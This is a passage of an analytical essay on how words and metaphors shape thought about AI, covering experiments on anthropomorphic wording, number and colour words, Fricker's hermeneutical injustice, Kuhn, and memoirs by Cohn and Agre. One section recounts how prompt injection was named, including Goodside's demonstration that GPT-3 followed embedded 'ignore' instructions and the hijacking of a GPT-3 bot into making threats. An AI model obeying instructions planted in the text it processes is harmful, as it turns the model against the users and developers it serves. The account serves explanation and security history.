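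Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, to see whether they would pick up the articles' language. Those who had read about language models in human-like terms did not become more likely to use such terms themselves than those who had read the plain version, with a Bayes factor of 18 in favour of no effect. Hou and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that the articles on dangers made people's own descriptions more anthropomorphic, but that Bayes factor was only 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

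The study covers one reading session, but critics of anthropomorphic language worry about years of exposure. About 89 per cent of participants had already used a chatbot, so most had probably encountered such language many times, and one more exposure may have made no difference (a problem known as pretreatment). A small shift could also be important if it affected millions of people. Hou and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

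The study of blame varied only the background reading, and everyone read the same descriptions of the accidents. It therefore did not test Brookings' concern, which is that a description of the accident itself might use "the system decided" in place of "the company released". But work by Petersen and Almor, summarised in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, found that presenting AI systems as agents or as instruments influenced how people divided responsibility between a system and its creators. Words in the agency category may therefore deserve more concern than words such as "think".

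### Trust in sixteen imaginary products

In an earlier experiment on trust, described in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for eight pairs of fictional products, such as two shopping assistants or two legal advisers. They randomly chose which product in each pair got an anthropomorphic description and which got a plain one. The 954 participants answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for themselves, and which they thought would give users better output.

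People chose the anthropomorphic description 51 per cent of the time on both questions, which is not significantly different from half. Bender and Inie, two of the most prominent critics of this language, were on the team that produced this result, which is some of the best evidence against one of their own claims.

Recommendation systems and personal assistants were exceptions. In the first of two rounds, people preferred descriptions that said these products could think, by about 56 to 44 on personal trust. The preference disappeared when the researchers then used this kind of language for other products, while recommendation systems and assistants kept some of their advantage with a different kind of human-like wording. This suggests that the product matters more than the type of word, although with so many comparisons a few would reach statistical significance by chance.

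The forced choice also makes the test less sensitive. In the first round, about four people in five chose the same shopping assistant for themselves however it was described, so the wording could sway only the rest. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the one they thought was less bad. If a description made people trust both products a little more, the test would not detect that effect.

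Designing a system to seem human is different from describing it in human terms. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features. A passenger deals with such features throughout the journey, whereas the reader of a pitch sees a few verbs. Results about chatbots that call themselves "I" therefore can't settle whether journalists should write that a chatbot "thinks".

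### When the text states the capacity outright

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 2,702 people in which they explicitly described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither.

Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people credit it with a mind and give moral consideration to AI in general, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. People also inferred each trait from the other. Those who read that an AI was sentient, for example, tended to assume that it was autonomous. But the autonomy description had no effect on which policies people supported, and the sentience description had an inconsistent effect.

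The third premise is partly right. People who come to believe that an AI feels or governs itself do react differently, even if they don't reliably want different laws. The second premise is weaker. Readers who are told that an AI has feelings learn something new, if they believe it, whereas most seem to take "the model thinks" as a figure of speech, like "the computer hates me". But they may instead have already thought of chatbots as thinking, and so learned nothing from the verb. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, and the second would be less reassuring.

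### The researchers McDermott had in mind

McDermott worried most about researchers who fool themselves. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a degree in computer science or a related field, or who had taken a course on AI, so their null result does not apply to those researchers.

The evidence on experts consists mainly of arguments and examples. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a "chain of thought". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Kambhampati and colleagues, who want to call these steps "intermediate computations" because the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. They argue that the language of reasoning has led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. An engineer who checks a model's written steps for signs of trouble could be misled by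 treating them as a full record of its thoughts.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* describes the related risk that a human label narrows the search for solutions. Researchers who see a model's flattery of users as a character weakness may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion, and neglect solutions that have no human counterpart. But human terms can also widen the search. Comparing a model's error to that of people who forget that the ark was Noah's gave researchers a name for the error and suggested that better questions might fix it, an idea the term "undesirable output" would not have suggested.

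## Whether people can think what they have no word for

Claim 5 is about things that have no name at all: a community with a conceptual gap overlooks them or reasons badly about them. Those are quite different failures, so the claim has two versions:

- In the strong version, people cannot have a thought if they have no word for what it is about.
- In the weak version, they can have the thought, but they find it harder to remember, share and act on.

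Suppose farmers who use the engineered soil bacteria have no word for a release that nobody can undo. If the strong version is true, they cannot think of the danger. If only the weak version is true, a farmer can still think "we'll never get this stuff out again", but has to explain the worry from scratch to every neighbour and may never learn that most of them share it.

### Whorf's hypothesis and Orwell's Newspeak

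Linguistic relativity is the idea that language shapes thought. It is also called the Whorfian hypothesis, after Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who studied the Hopi language in the 1930s. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) quotes a passage in which Whorf wrote that the same physical evidence does not lead all observers to the same picture of the universe unless their languages are similar or "can in some way be calibrated". That could mean that Hopi speakers can't think what English speakers think, or only that they usually don't.

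In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the government acts on the strong version of this idea. It is replacing English with Newspeak, which has fewer words in every edition of the dictionary. "Free" survives only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice", so that citizens will be unable to think of political freedom. Orwell qualified the claim, writing that disloyal thoughts would become unthinkable "at least so far as thought is dependent on words".

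The psychologist Peter Gordon split the strong version into two testable questions: whether one language has terms that cannot be translated into another, and whether people who lack such a term also lack the concept. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) sets aside words like "molecule", because people spoke English perfectly well before anyone coined it. Most technology policy vocabulary is of this kind. Number words belong to the basic vocabulary of English, so the strong version is more likely to hold for them.

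### Counting without number words

Gordon worked with the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon who then numbered fewer than 200. Their only words for quantity seemed to mean roughly "one", "two" and "many". Gordon laid out rows of objects and asked participants to match each with a row of batteries. Seven took part, and four men supplied most of the data.

The Pirahã did well with two or three objects. With larger rows, they were still right about three-quarters of the time in the simplest task, but their accuracy fell in harder tasks, in some cases to zero for the largest rows. Their answers were still right on average, with a scatter of about 15 per cent, much like those of college students who estimate without counting. Someone who estimates eight objects with that much scatter will get exactly eight about a third of the time. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could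 not represent even four or five objects exactly, and called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, returned with a translator, tested 14 adults and found that the Pirahã have no exact number words. When they added spools of thread one at a time, everybody called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few". Participants then had to match the spools with the same number of balloons.

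| Where the spools were | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row, in full view | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| In a row of uneven groups, in full view | 50 of 56 (89%) |
| In a row stretching away from the participant | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In a row that the researcher then hid behind a folder | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| In an opaque cup, after the researcher dropped them in one by one | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The 96 per cent in the first task contradicts Gordon's result, which Frank and colleagues suspect was affected by his batteries rolling about on an uneven surface. People who had no word for "one" evidently understood that an extra balloon made the answer wrong. They failed when they had to remember a quantity over time or from one place to another, as you do when you count the guests in one room and fetch plates from another. Frank and colleagues therefore call number words a "cognitive technology",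 a tool for keeping track of exact quantities.

A defender of the strong version can reply that participants could solve the first task by putting one balloon next to each spool, without ever thinking "there are eight". Frank and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the Pirahã have a concept of exactly eight. But failing the harder tasks doesn't prove that the concept is missing either. Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, report that when English speakers are unable to count, they match quantities much as the Pirahã do. English speakers certainly have the concept of eight, so they must have temporarily lost the use of the words.

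Another weakness of comparisons between peoples is that the Pirahã differ from English speakers in far more than vocabulary. They trade without money, for example, and so have less practice with exact quantities. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi avoided some of this problem in *Exact number concepts depend on language* by studying the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language has a full counting system that not everyone has mastered. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. People who could count to about 20 and people who could count beyond 40 both did fairly well at simple matching. In harder tasks, those who knew fewer number words seemed to switch from exact answers to estimates at about the highest number they could count to. This ties the ability to give exact answers closely to knowing the words, though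 people who can count further may also have had more schooling.

People can sometimes use other tools in place of words. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of children in northern Australia whose languages, Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa, have no words for high exact numbers. These children did as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne on exact number tasks, but they relied on spatial strategies, while the Melbourne children used language.

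The number experiments thus support the weak version, at least for memory. They rule out the strong version for the idea that adding or removing one item makes a difference, but leave open whether it holds for the idea of exactly eight.

### Two Russian words for blue

Russian has no single everyday word for "blue", so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, tested whether this distinction affects how fast people tell blues apart. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched it. Sometimes the wrong square had the same Russian name as the right one, and sometimes it had the other name.

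The researchers analysed the answers of 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers. In some rounds participants also had to remember a pattern of shaded squares, and in others they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number, which occupies the part of the mind that handles words. The table gives average times in milliseconds for the harder comparisons, between very similar blues.

| Extra task | Russian speakers, different names | Russian speakers, same name | Advantage for different names | The same advantage among English speakers |
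|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 124 | 14 |
| Remember a pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 108 | 11 |
| Rehearse digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | −65 | 3 |

Russian speakers were about a tenth of a second faster at telling two blues apart when Russian had different names for them, but not while they were rehearsing digits. They seem to have been using the words as they looked, because a lasting change in their vision should have helped them even during the rehearsal. English speakers showed no clear advantage, yet when asked to sort the colours into light and dark blue, they drew the line in almost the same place as the Russian speakers. They could see the distinction and describe it in two words, so this result, too, supports only the weak version.

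Even that support is uncertain. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the colour test in two experiments, without the extra tasks, and found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues. They suspect that Winawer and colleagues' result came from the colours themselves, because people take longer to tell very dark blues apart, and those pairs shared a name. The delay could have been greater among the Russian speakers, who were slower overall.

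This explanation is incomplete, because the dark pairs were just as dark while people rehearsed digits, and the advantage disappeared anyway. The first of the new experiments was also limited, because it had only 17 Russian speakers and its monitor could not display five of the original 20 blues. But an effect that depends so much on the set-up can't be large. Research on other subjects has similar problems. *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries* warns that many earlier studies of linguistic relativity were too small, or compared people from different cultures.

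### An experience without a name

Even if words make little difference to what one person can think, they could matter more to a group, whose members have to make themselves understood. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the best-known example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller.

Carmita Wood worked in a laboratory at Cornell University in the early 1970s, where a professor repeatedly touched her against her will. She took the stairs so that he couldn't corner her in the lift, asked for a transfer, and finally left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had quit. Wood was ashamed and didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the authorities turned down her claim. In 1975, women at Cornell who had compared experiences decided to speak out publicly and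 needed a name for what had happened to them. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before they settled on "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls what Wood suffered hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation). It occurs when a gap in a community's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. The professor had no name for his behaviour either, but Fricker does not count him as a victim, because the gap suited him. The gap also arose unjustly, because few women then worked in law, journalism or politics, where much of the shared vocabulary comes from.

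Wood's case counts against the strong version. She took the stairs to avoid a man, so she had noticed something and was acting on it. The women at Cornell also had to recognise what their experiences had in common before they could name it. Wood lacked a description that an official would understand and accept. The philosopher Rebecca Mason goes further, arguing that people in Wood's position may understand their experience well enough among themselves, while those with power fail to take up that understanding. If so, the problem was more the official's vocabulary than Wood's ability to understand what was happening to her.

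By 1986 the US Supreme Court had recognised sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination. It is hard to tell how much of that change the name produced, because the women's movement was also organising protests and bringing lawsuits. But a law has to identify what it forbids, and the phrase "personal reasons" could not have identified harassment.

### Rival scientists and untranslatable words

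The historian of science Thomas Kuhn found a different kind of gap, in which two groups share a word but classify the world differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet". Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, while followers of Copernicus did the reverse. Swapping one word for another cannot fix this, because each meaning depends on a whole account of what moves around what.

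Kuhn called such theories "incommensurable", a term from mathematics for quantities with no common measure. He later explained in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (Kuhn, 1983) that he meant nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. He had run into the problem as a student, when passages of Aristotle's physics made no sense to him. He understood them once he realised that the word he read as "motion" also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change.

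Kuhn first wrote that supporters of rival theories work in different worlds, which resembles the strong version of claim 5. He later narrowed the idea to small clusters of terms that define one another, and insisted that people can still compare incommensurable theories. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that two theories can refer to the same things even if their terms differ in meaning, which gives people one way to compare them. For example, a follower of Ptolemy and a follower of Copernicus can both point at Mars, predict where it will be next month, and check whose prediction was right.

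Davidson thought that the idea of a radically different conceptual scheme, meaning a whole system of concepts, made no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scheme completely different from ours would be a language whose sentences were largely true but which we could not translate.
2. We have no grasp of what makes a foreign sentence true apart from translating it. To say when "Schnee ist weiß" is true, an English speaker says that snow is white.
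3. So nothing could give us grounds for recognising such a scheme.

Davidson extends the argument to languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl" (both are two-masted boats). The friend may have misidentified the boat or may use "yawl" differently. We can decide which only by assuming that the friend is right about most other things. If someone disagreed with us about almost everything, we couldn't work out what their words meant, so we could never establish that their concepts were radically unlike ours.

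Davidson also points out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn described old theories in modern language. Davidson suggests that Kuhn's rival scientists may be "only words apart". Kuhn replied that a historian who explains Aristotle's "motion" at length has learned part of another language and is teaching it rather than translating it. But if readers can learn it from a few paragraphs of English, then English speakers could grasp the old meaning, which the strong version rules out.

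One can doubt the second premise, or object that an alien scheme might exist even if we could never recognise it. But even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it does not refute the weak version. He grants that what is easy to express in one language may be hard in another, and that we can identify failures of translation "when they are local enough". Fricker's case is about as local as a gap can be, since both words in "sexual harassment" were already in the dictionary and anyone who spoke English could follow an explanation of the new term.

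### Naming "prompt injection"

Conceptual gaps in technology usually close quickly because engineers name things all the time. In September 2022, Riley Goodside demonstrated a weakness in GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked it to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained instructions to ignore that request and produce a taunt instead, which GPT-3 did. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, and the model could not reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the user's text.

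The next day, 12 September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a username without checking it, an attacker can type part of a command instead and make the database delete its records.

The name "prompt injection" made the attack easier to look up. Willison links to a research paper on the same weakness whose title includes "Handcrafted Adversarial Examples", a phrase few people worried about a chatbot would have searched for. Days later, Twitter users took control of a recruitment company's GPT-3 bot and got it to threaten the president. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a bot "Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks", so anyone who knows the term can find it. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster the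 name helped people find such information.

It also helped with teaching. Four days after Willison's proposal, Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained the attack to hobbyists by comparing it with SQL injection, so programmers who knew the old attack could quickly understand the new one. In both, a system wrongly treats data from a user as an instruction.

But the comparison also suggested a fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, and Willison hoped at first that something similar would work for language models. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, published the same day as Hackaday's article, he admitted he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably. By April 2023, he considered the separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the way language models then worked. The name had suggested a solution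 that did not carry over from databases to language models, which fits claim 3. But it did not simply mislead Willison, who had written from the start that he had no idea how feasible the solution was.

A name gives people who write rules something to put on a list. In 2023 OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, ranked prompt injection first among the risks for software built on language models. The name also makes it easier to hold a company to account. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison complained that the company had published too little about prompt injection, and its head of security then addressed the problem by name. Rules could have described the problem instead, for example as "text from outsiders that a model follows as an instruction", but each organisation might have worded the description differently.

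None of this supports the strong version. Goodside found the weakness, showed it to others and suggested a partial defence without the term. The case is a poor test of the weak version, because the attack went without this name for only about a day after Goodside's demonstration. Fricker's example is more informative about what happens when a gap lasts for years.

### The argument from conceptual gaps

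People who propose new terms for AI often rely on an argument like this one:

1. A community has no shared term for something that matters to it.
2. Without a shared term, people find the thing harder to remember, report, look up and discuss.
3. Problems that people seldom report or discuss get less research, money and regulation than they deserve.
4. So the community deals with the thing worse than it would if it had a term.
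5. So someone should introduce a term.

Only the second premise is about language and thought, and the weak version is enough to support it. The strong version would undermine the argument. If people could not think of anything they had no word for, no member of the community could assert the first premise, because saying that something has no name requires thinking of it.

The claim that people lack a word needs checking, because outsiders can easily miss one. A published description of Awetý, another Amazonian language, reported five or ten number words. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues found 20, and the 12 Awetý speakers they tested did about as well as Portuguese speakers on tasks with up to 20 objects. Similarly, a policy researcher may say there is no word for something that engineers named years ago.

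The second and third premises are easiest to see with a reporting form. Suppose a regulator asks farmers to report problems with the soil bacteria under "spill", "contamination", "faulty product" or "other". The bacteria spread to neighbouring land on ten farms. Four farmers tick "spill", three tick "contamination" and three write something under "other". All ten know what happened, but the regulator sees three minor problems instead of one serious one. In much the same way, the entry "personal reasons" obscured why Carmita Wood had left her job.

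The experiments support the second premise less directly. Number words help people remember quantities because each word has a fixed place in a sequence. A single term such as "prompt injection" mostly abbreviates a phrase that people could already say, so it probably helps less with memory and more with search and record-keeping, which none of these experiments tested. The third premise is plausible but hard to test, because causation can run the other way. A community that doesn't care about a problem has little reason to name it, and introducing a name will not make the community care about the problem.

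The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest part. A community might benefit from having some term and still be worse off with the one it gets. For example, if the regulator adds a box for "escape", farmers will report the spread of the bacteria under one heading, but some readers will imagine organisms that somebody could round up and put back.

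## How a dominant frame stops being noticed

Suppose the regulator adds the box for "escape" and ten years go by. The officials now in charge count escapes every quarter, pay a team to recapture the bacteria, and argue about whether the team needs more money. None of them asks whether anyone can recapture soil bacteria. Claim 6, that dominant frames go unnoticed, is about situations like this.

A frame goes unnoticed when people rely on its assumptions without seeing that they could be otherwise. An official who thinks recapture is hopeless has noticed the frame, even if they never say so. So has an official who considered that objection and rejected it. Both may behave exactly like a colleague who never thought of the objection, which makes claim 6 the hardest of the six to test.

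### Pictures, doxa and parcels

The most famous statement of this idea is Ludwig Wittgenstein's line in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "A picture held us captive." The picture, which he had accepted as a young man, was that words stand for things and every sentence says how things are. He came to think that the forms of ordinary language kept suggesting this picture, so philosophers met it again whenever they tried to examine it. Orders, jokes and greetings don't fit the picture, but philosophers who knew about them didn't see that they mattered.

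The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the word "doxa" for what a society takes so much for granted that nobody states it. He contrasted it with orthodoxy, which people defend because somebody has challenged it. By this standard, the race metaphor in AI policy is not doxa, because officials and their critics argue about it openly.

The linguist Michael Reddy gave an example from everyday English in *The conduit metaphor*, a 1979 reply to Schön's work on generative metaphors. Listeners have to work out what a speaker means, partly from what they already know. But people say they "put thoughts into words" and "get ideas across", as if a sentence were a parcel with a meaning inside. This implies that the listener only has to unwrap it, and that any misunderstanding is the speaker's fault. Reddy estimated that about 70 per cent of English expressions for talking about language treat communication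 this way. Grady's *The "Conduit Metaphor" Revisited* reports that Lakoff and Johnson named Reddy's work as an inspiration for their own.

But a metaphor that is hard to avoid can still be easy to notice. Vazquez Orta points out that many people who say "she took the words out of my mouth" would recognise something metaphorical in it.

### How a frame could fade from view

One explanation is that repeated use turns a metaphor into an ordinary meaning of the word. *The Career of Metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) gives the example of "roadblock", which presumably once meant only a barrier across a road. After people had called fear and many other things roadblocks, the word gained a second meaning, any obstacle to a goal. Listeners could then put fear in that category without comparing it to a barrier. Eventually people may forget the original meaning. Few people who call a film a blockbuster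 know that the word once meant a bomb that could demolish a city block.

In one of Bowdle and Gentner's experiments, 32 people took about 3.1 seconds to interpret a new comparison, 2.2 seconds for a familiar type and just under 2 seconds for a literal statement. In another, they tried to make new comparisons become familiar faster. Some of the 48 students read that an acrobat and a figure skater are each "like a butterfly", then completed a third sentence of the same kind. Later they rated whether it was more natural to say that a ballerina "is like a butterfly" or "is a butterfly". The practice raised the average preference for "is" from 3.52 to 3.87 on a ten-point scale. Long-established metaphors scored about 6.1, so the practice closed roughly an eighth of the gap. Outside the laboratory, a new comparison typically takes decades or centuries to become an established metaphor.

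With repeated use, a metaphor's image fades and people stop noticing it, but the metaphor may also stop influencing them. "Blockbuster" originally meant a large bomb, but the word no longer makes people think of bombs when it describes a film. A faded metaphor can still mislead people only if its conclusions became part of the word's meaning before the image faded. "Escape" might be an example if officials still assumed that recapture was possible long after they had stopped picturing a runaway animal.

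Institutions can also preserve a frame. Once the recapture team has a budget, an official can approve next year's money without thinking about why the team exists. Court rulings can have a similar effect. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), Brigitte Nerlich, who studies metaphors in science, quotes the argument that if AI is a brain, then training it is learning, and copyright holders cannot object. If a court based a ruling on that comparison, a later lawyer could cite the ruling without mentioning brains.

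Finally, people who depart from the usual vocabulary can lose standing. A junior official who says that nobody can recapture bacteria may sound as if they haven't understood the job. At first, the official just stays silent and still sees the problem. But people who join later may never hear the objection, so it may not occur to them. Two people who learned the language of a specialised field have described how its assumptions became hard to see.

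### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how Carol Cohn learned the language of nuclear strategists and how it affected her thinking. In the summer of 1984, she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons with 47 other college teachers. She then spent a year at a university centre for defence technology and arms control, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students.

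At first the words shocked Cohn. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. A "surgically clean" strike was one aimed at weapons and command centres, though official American estimates of the deaths it would cause ranged from 2 million to 50 million. She also found the language fun. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were called "slick'ems". Rattling off the acronyms made her feel in control, and nuclear war frightened her less the more she talked this way.

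Cohn had decided to ask her questions in plain English. However well informed her questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she gave up and used terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes". She then had long and interesting conversations but could no longer express her own concerns. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons.

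One sentence puzzled her until she asked what the strategists were counting. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had written that if every missile carried a single warhead, neither side would want to strike first, because "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". The reasoning assumes that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles:

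| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 600 | 100 |
| Missiles the other side loses | 300 | 500 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 400 | 900 |
| Missiles the other side has left | 700 | 500 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker ends up with fewer missiles than its opponent, but if each carries ten, it ends up with more, which strategists called an "incentive to strike first". The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only missiles. In the first column, the attacker is "worse off" even though 600 nuclear warheads have exploded in the other country and none in its own.

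Cohn writes that "within a few weeks, what had once been remarkable became unnoticeable". She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. Once she became excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was appalled that she had been treating the moral arguments as if they were not enough. At other times, she compared two proposals at length before she noticed that both assumed the arms race should be managed, not ended. She had known before she arrived that this assumption was open to question, but seemed to have forgotten it.

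Her essay also contains evidence that the strategists noticed more than this story suggests. They laughed at President Reagan for naming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", although they themselves called it a "damage limitation weapon". Cohn cites interviews by Steven Kull in which some strategists seemed aware, at least sometimes, that their models did not match the real world. They justified using the models by saying that other people believed in them, but couldn't identify those people.

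Cohn also does not think that better words would solve the problem. If analysts had to say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage", they would still be working with a theory about weapons. She even doubts that the theory has much influence on decisions about nuclear weapons, and thinks it mostly serves as a "curtain" that hides the real reasons for them. If so, a frame could dominate how experts talk but have little effect on what governments do.

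### Learning to read outside AI

Philip Agre, who received his doctorate in 1988 for work at MIT's AI laboratory, took much longer to see past his field's assumptions. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he recalls that he started graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computers. He took a year off to travel and read, and spent a long time looking for an original thesis topic. Whatever he tried, the field's methods led him back to a solution that somebody had already published.

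Books from other fields didn't help Agre at first, because he read everything as a description of how some mechanism worked. He could follow the vocabulary, but a text that wasn't about a mechanism seemed vague to him.

Agre's main example of how AI's vocabulary protected its ideas is the word "planning". In a program, a plan was a specific data structure, much like a small program. When researchers applied the word to people, it covered any behaviour that had an order or purpose. So when Agre denied that people get through the day by making plans and executing them, other researchers thought he was denying that human behaviour was organised at all. No counterexample could count against planning in the broad sense, and this made the narrow theory, that people construct and execute plans as programs do, look safe too.

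He began to find his way out by keeping a notebook. For a couple of years, he wrote down small episodes from daily life in great detail, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. He named patterns he noticed, and then began to see the same patterns in other activities. As he recorded more, his days looked less like what he had learned about them from AI.

To find words for this, Agre turned to two critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman, who led him to the philosopher Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. He couldn't understand either until he stopped translating them into mechanisms and learned their language on its own terms, which he remembers as dizzying. Then he read a book by Michel Foucault, who suggested that two opposing schools may belong to a single system of ideas. Agre applied this to behaviourism and to the psychology of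 mental processes, which had rebelled against it. He thinks Foucault was the first to make sense to him because the book's structural approach was close to the technical thinking he was used to.

Other AI researchers told Agre that if his ideas were better, he should build a program that outperformed theirs. His fellow student David Chapman wrote Pengi with some help from Agre. The program played a video game by responding to each situation as it arose. Agre later saw that Pengi still depended on some of the old assumptions, such as a bird's-eye view of its world. Many researchers cited the work, partly because the American military had become interested in battlefield robots. Ideas of this kind spread under the name "reactive planning", and the field came to treat an alternative to planning as a type of planning.

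In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masis (2025) summarises Agre's conclusion that historically contingent metaphors and assumptions have shaped AI. Someone who hasn't noticed a frame fails to see that these metaphors and assumptions could have been different.

### How much two memoirs can show

These accounts are good evidence that a frame can go unnoticed for a while. Cohn's is especially useful because she remembers the thoughts she later lost. She had stopped asking her old questions, whereas if she had only become better informed, she would have had answers to them.

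These accounts are much weaker evidence about the cause. Cohn's colleagues, daily work and social position changed along with her vocabulary. People also get used to horrible things without euphemisms, as surgeons get used to blood. Agre admits that his retelling makes his path sound simpler than it was, and that he understood the field in this way only afterwards.

Two cases also can't show how common the experience is. People can describe being caught in a frame only after they have left it, and someone who learned the jargon without ill effects has no reason to write a memoir about it. Since both writers left the frame, neither case supports the stronger claim that a frame can trap people permanently. A frame that nobody could ever notice would raise Davidson's problem with untranslatable schemes, because we could have no evidence that it existed.

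The later history of AI also complicates Agre's story. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes the field's move from hand-coded rules to neural networks, which adjust numerical weights to reduce their errors. Most researchers were persuaded because the networks performed better, which was the test Agre's colleagues had set him. So a technical field can drop a central idea without first learning to criticise its own vocabulary, though researchers still use words such as "planning" and "reasoning" for what the new systems do.

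### Could any evidence count against the claim?

Other newcomers told Cohn that after a while "you stop hearing it" and "come to see that the language, itself, is not the problem". These remarks don't support claim 6, because someone who believes it could count either answer in its favor. The believer can take the remarks as proof that the language had taken over the newcomers' thinking. If the newcomers had said that the language was a problem, the believer could have replied that a few perceptive people always see through a dominant frame.

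Suppose 80 per cent of newcomers whom the language had captured would call it harmless, and so would 80 per cent of newcomers who had examined it carefully and found it harmless. The Bayes factor is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so a newcomer calling the language harmless is no evidence either way. To test claim 6, researchers need observations that are more likely if people have failed to notice a frame than if they have noticed it. They could look for four signs, though each has an innocent explanation.

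| Sign | How to check for it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People don't cite the frame as an influence | Show by experiment that the frame changes answers, then ask people what influenced them | It didn't influence most of them |
| Alternatives are missing from a body of texts | Choose the texts and list the alternatives in advance, then count | People considered the alternatives years ago and rejected them |
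| Opponents argue inside the frame | Record which assumptions both sides share | The shared assumptions are true |
| Institutions assume it | Examine laws, budgets, forms and measures | Officials see the problem but find change too expensive |

Few participants in the crime experiments cited the metaphor, for instance, but the innocent explanation may be correct in that case. The last three signs are better evidence of a frame's dominance than of people's failure to notice it. To learn whether people notice the frame, researchers would still have to ask participants to name it and an alternative to it.

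A stronger test would follow people through their training, as Cohn did informally. Newcomers to a field would write down their questions about it on the first day and again a year later. The researchers would then show them any questions that had disappeared from the second list. People who had dropped a question for good reason should be able to answer it or explain why it was confused, while those who had stopped noticing the frame would more likely be surprised, as Cohn was, at having forgotten the question. A comparison group that learned the same facts in plain language would help show whether the vocabulary was responsible.

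### Is "intelligence" an unnoticed metaphor?

The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) treats "intelligence" as the central metaphor of AI policy. This short note for policymakers warns that metaphors can be so powerful that people struggle to imagine or discuss a subject in other terms. It asks whether new metaphors could help people set more ambitious goals for AI and new criteria for success.

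"Intelligence" clearly shows one of the four signs, because people who disagree about AI often share the metaphor. When President Trump attacked the name "artificial intelligence", he objected only to "artificial". Sinha points out that "super intelligence" keeps the old comparison with human minds. Like Cohn's two proposals, the two names differ in detail but share their main assumption.

The evidence from institutions is mixed. The European Union named its 2024 law the AI Act, three years after the Parliament's note. But the American legal definition of AI doesn't compare it with people. That comparison has more influence on how people measure progress. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would outperform human workers at every task. A forecaster who thought of AI as a new kind of library might instead have asked how many people could find a reliable answer.

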